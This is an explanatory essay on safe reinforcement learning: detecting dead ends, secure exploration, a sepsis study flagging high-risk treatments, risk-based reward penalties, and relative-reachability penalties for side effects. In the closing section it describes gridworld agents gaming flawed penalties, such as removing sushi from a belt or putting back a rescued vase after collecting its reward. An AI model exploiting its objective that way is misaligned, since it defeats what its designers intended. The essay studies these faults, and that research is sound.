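The three-state example shows why false alarms are the worse error for a planner. Suppose the safe route has two steps, costing 1 and 2, and the planner wrongly marks the state between them as a dead end. The safe route then appears to cost 1 + D, while the risky action costs 1 + 0.5 × D. The agent chooses the risky action at every positive D, and raising the penalty D increases the difference in cost. The planner won't correct the error, because it doesn't search beyond a state it has marked as a dead end.

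If the planner instead fails to recognise the real dead end, d, planning takes longer, but the estimate for d still reaches D and the final policy is correct. This failure is more serious for a learner that applies the penalty only at dead ends it recognises, because failing at d may then add no cost.

### Learning how likely failure is

SixthSense needs a description of what each action does, which a learner doesn't have. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that learns from failures alone. It assumes that the agent receives a signal when it reaches an undesired end, such as a crash, but none when it enters a dead end. A dead end here is a state from which every run reaches an undesired end, so a state in which a robot stays stuck forever wouldn't count.

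A proposed condition called security limits how often an exploring agent chooses actions that may lead to a dead end. If an action leads to a dead end with probability x, the agent should choose it with probability at most 1 − x. For example, if an action is 80% likely to lead to a dead end, the agent should choose it no more than 20% of the time in that state.

The agent doesn't know x, so it learns a second value function, Q_e(s, a), alongside the ordinary one. The reward for this function is −1 on reaching an undesired end and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A failed run therefore scores −1 and any other run scores 0. Q_e assumes that after taking action a, the agent does everything it can to avoid failure, so −Q_e(s, a) is the lowest probability of failure that it can still achieve. (MAXPROB is the mirror image, since it maximises the probability of success.)

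The rule is then to choose each action with probability at most 1 + Q_e(s, a). It satisfies the security condition for the following reason:

1. With probability x, the action leads to a dead end. All of these runs fail and score −1, so they contribute −x to Q_e.
2. The remaining runs score 0 at best.
3. Q_e is therefore at most −x, and 1 + Q_e is at most 1 − x.

Discounting would make late failures count for less, so the values would no longer correspond to probabilities and the limit on a fatal action would be too loose.

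The patent application *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020) describes a simple way to apply the rule. The agent chooses actions at random, with each action's probability proportional to 1 + Q_e. All the estimates start at 0, which the application calls a "presumption of innocence", so every action is equally likely at first. In the three-state example, Q_e ends up at −0.5 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so the agent then takes the risky action one time in three instead of one time in two.

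This random walk can't guarantee security in every state, although they say it does. Suppose a state has only two actions, which lead to dead ends with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Security then requires the agent to choose them with probabilities of at most 0.1 and 0.2. These limits add up to only 0.3, but the agent must choose one of the actions, so the random walk scales the probabilities up to 1/3 and 2/3, which both exceed the limits. The problem doesn't arise if at least one action is free of risk, because the limits then add up to 1 or more.

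### Crossing the bridge

The method is meant for environments with what Fatemi and colleagues call a bridge effect, where dead ends are numerous and rewards are far from the start. In their test game, an agent has no reward to learn from until it crosses a bridge, and any step off the bridge begins a fall of random length. If one of two moves at each square were fatal, an agent moving at random would cross a 25-step bridge about once in 34 million attempts.

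But the secured agent learns from each fall where the edge is. It gradually stops choosing the moves that led to falls, so it gets further along the bridge. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri report that it learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 episodes. The three standard ways of exploring they tested for comparison could need millions of episodes on shorter bridges, of length 11 to 15. The 2019 paper also extends the method to neural networks and tests it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game.

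These results concern the speed of learning, and the agent still has to fall into dead ends to learn. This is harmless in a game but may be unacceptable for a real robot. Security is also a weak requirement. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, security lets the agent take it half the time, and so fail on a quarter of its visits to that state. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can be stricter from the start with probabilistic shielding.

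### Dead ends in hospital records

A medical algorithm cannot be allowed to learn by trying out fatal treatments, so *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to existing records of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A medical dead end is a condition in which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. The aim was to identify treatments to avoid, which needs less evidence than finding the best treatment.

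The records covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each record was divided into four-hour steps with 44 measurements. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network learned values with a reward of −1 for death, and another with a reward of +1 for recovery. In theory the second value equals the first plus 1, because every stay ends in death or recovery. Comparing the two values is therefore a check on training errors, although the networks may share mistakes because they learned from the same records.

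A true dead end has a value of exactly −1 in the first network. Because the estimates are imprecise, the researchers set the red-flag threshold for the median value across the 25 treatments at −0.25 (0.75 in the recovery network). A red flag therefore means an estimated risk of death of about 25% or more.

They tested the networks on 2,942 held-out patients, 282 of whom died. At 24 hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

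Even with low false positive rates, a large share of the flags can be wrong, because survivors outnumbered patients who died by more than nine to one. If the 48-hour percentages apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and about five who survived. Nobody survives a true dead end, so more than a third of these flags were wrong.

Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, lining up their records by the time of each patient's first flag. The two groups looked similar before the flag and diverged afterwards. Estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply. The treatments given had lower estimated values than the five best of the 25 treatment options. The researchers conclude that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have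 contributed to some of the deaths.

Records alone can't establish this. Doctors give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, so heavier treatment would precede death even if it did no harm. Fatemi and colleagues reply that the groups had similar values and clinical scores before the flag, so they weren't inherently different. But aligning patients at the moment their value crosses a threshold makes their values similar at that moment, and a doctor may notice signs of decline that the 44 measurements don't include.

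A further difficulty is that death is defined as the last entry in the record of a patient who died. This entry may come days before biological death, and the definition includes cases where the patient asked for treatment to stop. The network may therefore learn to classify a condition as hopeless partly because doctors or patients have tended to give up at that point. If a hospital withdrew treatment because of this classification, it would help make the prediction come true.

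Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to withhold care. They call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that they did not test it at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against. Given this evidence, it seems reasonable to use a flag to prompt a doctor to take another look at a patient, since a false alarm would then take up a few minutes of the doctor's time.

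### Charging for predicted risk

The security rule changes how the agent explores but not its rewards. Zhang and Guo instead penalise the agent for danger before it fails. They train a classifier to estimate p, the probability that an action in a given state will lead to an unsafe state, and subtract β × p from the reward at every step, where the weight β scales the penalty.

The classifier is trained to compare actions from runs that failed with actions from all runs, rather than with actions labelled safe, because an action that hasn't led to failure yet may do so later. The classifier's output, F, converts into a probability through p = F/(1 − F). During training, any run in which p rises above 0.9 is stopped, so that the agent can learn from a dangerous situation without failing.

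When the only penalty comes at the end, a learner needs many updates to carry its effect back to the early steps. Predicted risk gives each of those steps its own penalty. If the risk rises evenly from 0.1 to 1 over the last ten steps and β is 10, the penalties are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The classifier can also recognise danger in a state the agent has never visited, if that state resembles a past failure.

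Zhang and Guo derive a minimum for β. Let H be the length of a run that fails, θ the level of risk that counts as dangerous, and T the number of steps before the risk passes θ. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, as before. At best, the failed run earns r_max at every step and pays β × θ at each of its last H − T steps. A safe run of the same length earns at least r_min per step. The safe run is certain to score higher if

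β > (1 − γ^H) × (r_max − r_min) / [θ × γ^T × (1 − γ^(H − T))]

T is estimated by assuming that risk rises linearly towards failure. With γ at 0.99, H at 100, a reward range of 1 and no risk at the start, a θ of 0.9 gives T = 90, and β has to exceed about 18. With θ at 0.5, the penalty applies to the last 50 steps instead of the last ten, so β only has to exceed 5.3.

The straight line is a convenient assumption. For a car approaching a wall, the risk may stay low until the last point at which the brakes can stop it, then jump to 1. The formula also assumes that safe runs incur no penalty. If the classifier wrongly assigns a risk of 0.1 to every step of a safe run, a β of 18 subtracts 1.8 from the reward at each step, more than the whole range of rewards. A weight large enough to deter failure can therefore also make the agent avoid harmless actions.

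Penalising predicted risk at every step also makes the total penalty depend on how long the danger lasts. Suppose two routes both end in a gamble with a 10% chance of failure, but one has ten uneventful steps before it. An accurate classifier predicts a risk of 0.1 at each of those steps too, so the longer route's total penalty is 1.1 × β and the shorter one's is 0.1 × β, although they fail equally often. If there is no discounting, a designer could avoid this by penalising each rise in predicted risk and rewarding each fall at the same rate. Over a whole run, the penalties minus the rewards would total β for a failure and 0 for a success, less β times the predicted risk at the start. That starting risk is the same for every policy if the designer fixes it in advance.

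Zhang and Guo tested their method on the same four kinds of simulated robot that Thomas and colleagues used for SMBPO. They ran each method three times on each robot, for a million steps per run. The new method did better than SMBPO on the hopper and humanoid. It did slightly worse on the ant and cheetah, where it needed more examples of failure early on. Both methods earned much higher rewards with fewer violations than two methods based on Lagrange multipliers. Three runs are too few to rank the new method against SMBPO, but the results suggest that an agent can get similar benefits without learning a model of its environment.

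Predicted risk also depends on the agent's skill. If a clumsy robot usually falls near a ledge, the classifier will treat the ledge as dangerous even though a more careful robot could walk along it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) blame this kind of error for overly cautious policies. They train a separate policy that ignores the task and only minimises safety cost, then use it to judge which states are dangerous. In an environment without randomness, a state is a dead end if even the best such policy can't avoid failure from there. This matches the definition of a dead end, which depends on what any policy could achieve.

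All these detectors still need failures to learn from, so the safety paradox that Yang and colleagues described applies to them: a detector may get worse as the agent gets safer.

### Dead ends that nobody has labelled

A designer can't label every failure in advance. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives the example of skiers, who avoid valleys that have no lift back up. They don't need a list of forbidden valleys, because they can see that they couldn't get back. Most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't check whether it will be able to return.

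Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, turn the precaution into a penalty. Let R(x, y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and slightly lower for each extra step in between. The penalty in state s is the average, over all states y, of

max{ 0, R(b, y) − R(s, y) }

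where b is a baseline state used for comparison. The agent pays for every state that has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline.

For example, suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 40 states. If we ignore the small deductions for distance, there is no penalty for moving around because the robot can always go back. Breaking one vase puts half of the states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only ten states within reach, so the penalty is 0.75. A simpler penalty for being unable to return to the start would be the same in both cases, so it wouldn't discourage a robot that had broken one vase from breaking the other.

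The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline b is the starting state, the penalty also covers irreversible changes that would have happened without the agent, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The unwanted behaviour is taking the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

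If b is instead the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another gridworld, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent may then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Combined with relative reachability, this baseline avoided the unwanted behaviour in their gridworlds, while simpler baselines and the simpler penalty did not. These were small environments built to expose particular faults. In much larger ones, the agent could only estimate how easily it could get from each state to every other.

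The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. With one vase and ten places for the robot to stand, there are 20 states, and breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach. If the model also distinguishes nine ways of arranging the pieces, and the robot can rearrange them, there are 100 states and breaking the vase puts only ten out of reach. The penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the damage is the same.

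The main objection is that many useful tasks require irreversible steps. A cook has to break eggs, and the penalty for breaking an egg is the same as for breaking a vase if both make the same share of states unreachable. Suppose that share is one half, an omelette is worth 1, and the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight. The agent will cook only if the weight is below 2. With a weight of 1.9, however, it will also break a vase whenever going around it would reduce its reward by more than 0.95. To protect the vase and still get the omelette, the designer has to tell the agent that vases matter more than eggs, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.
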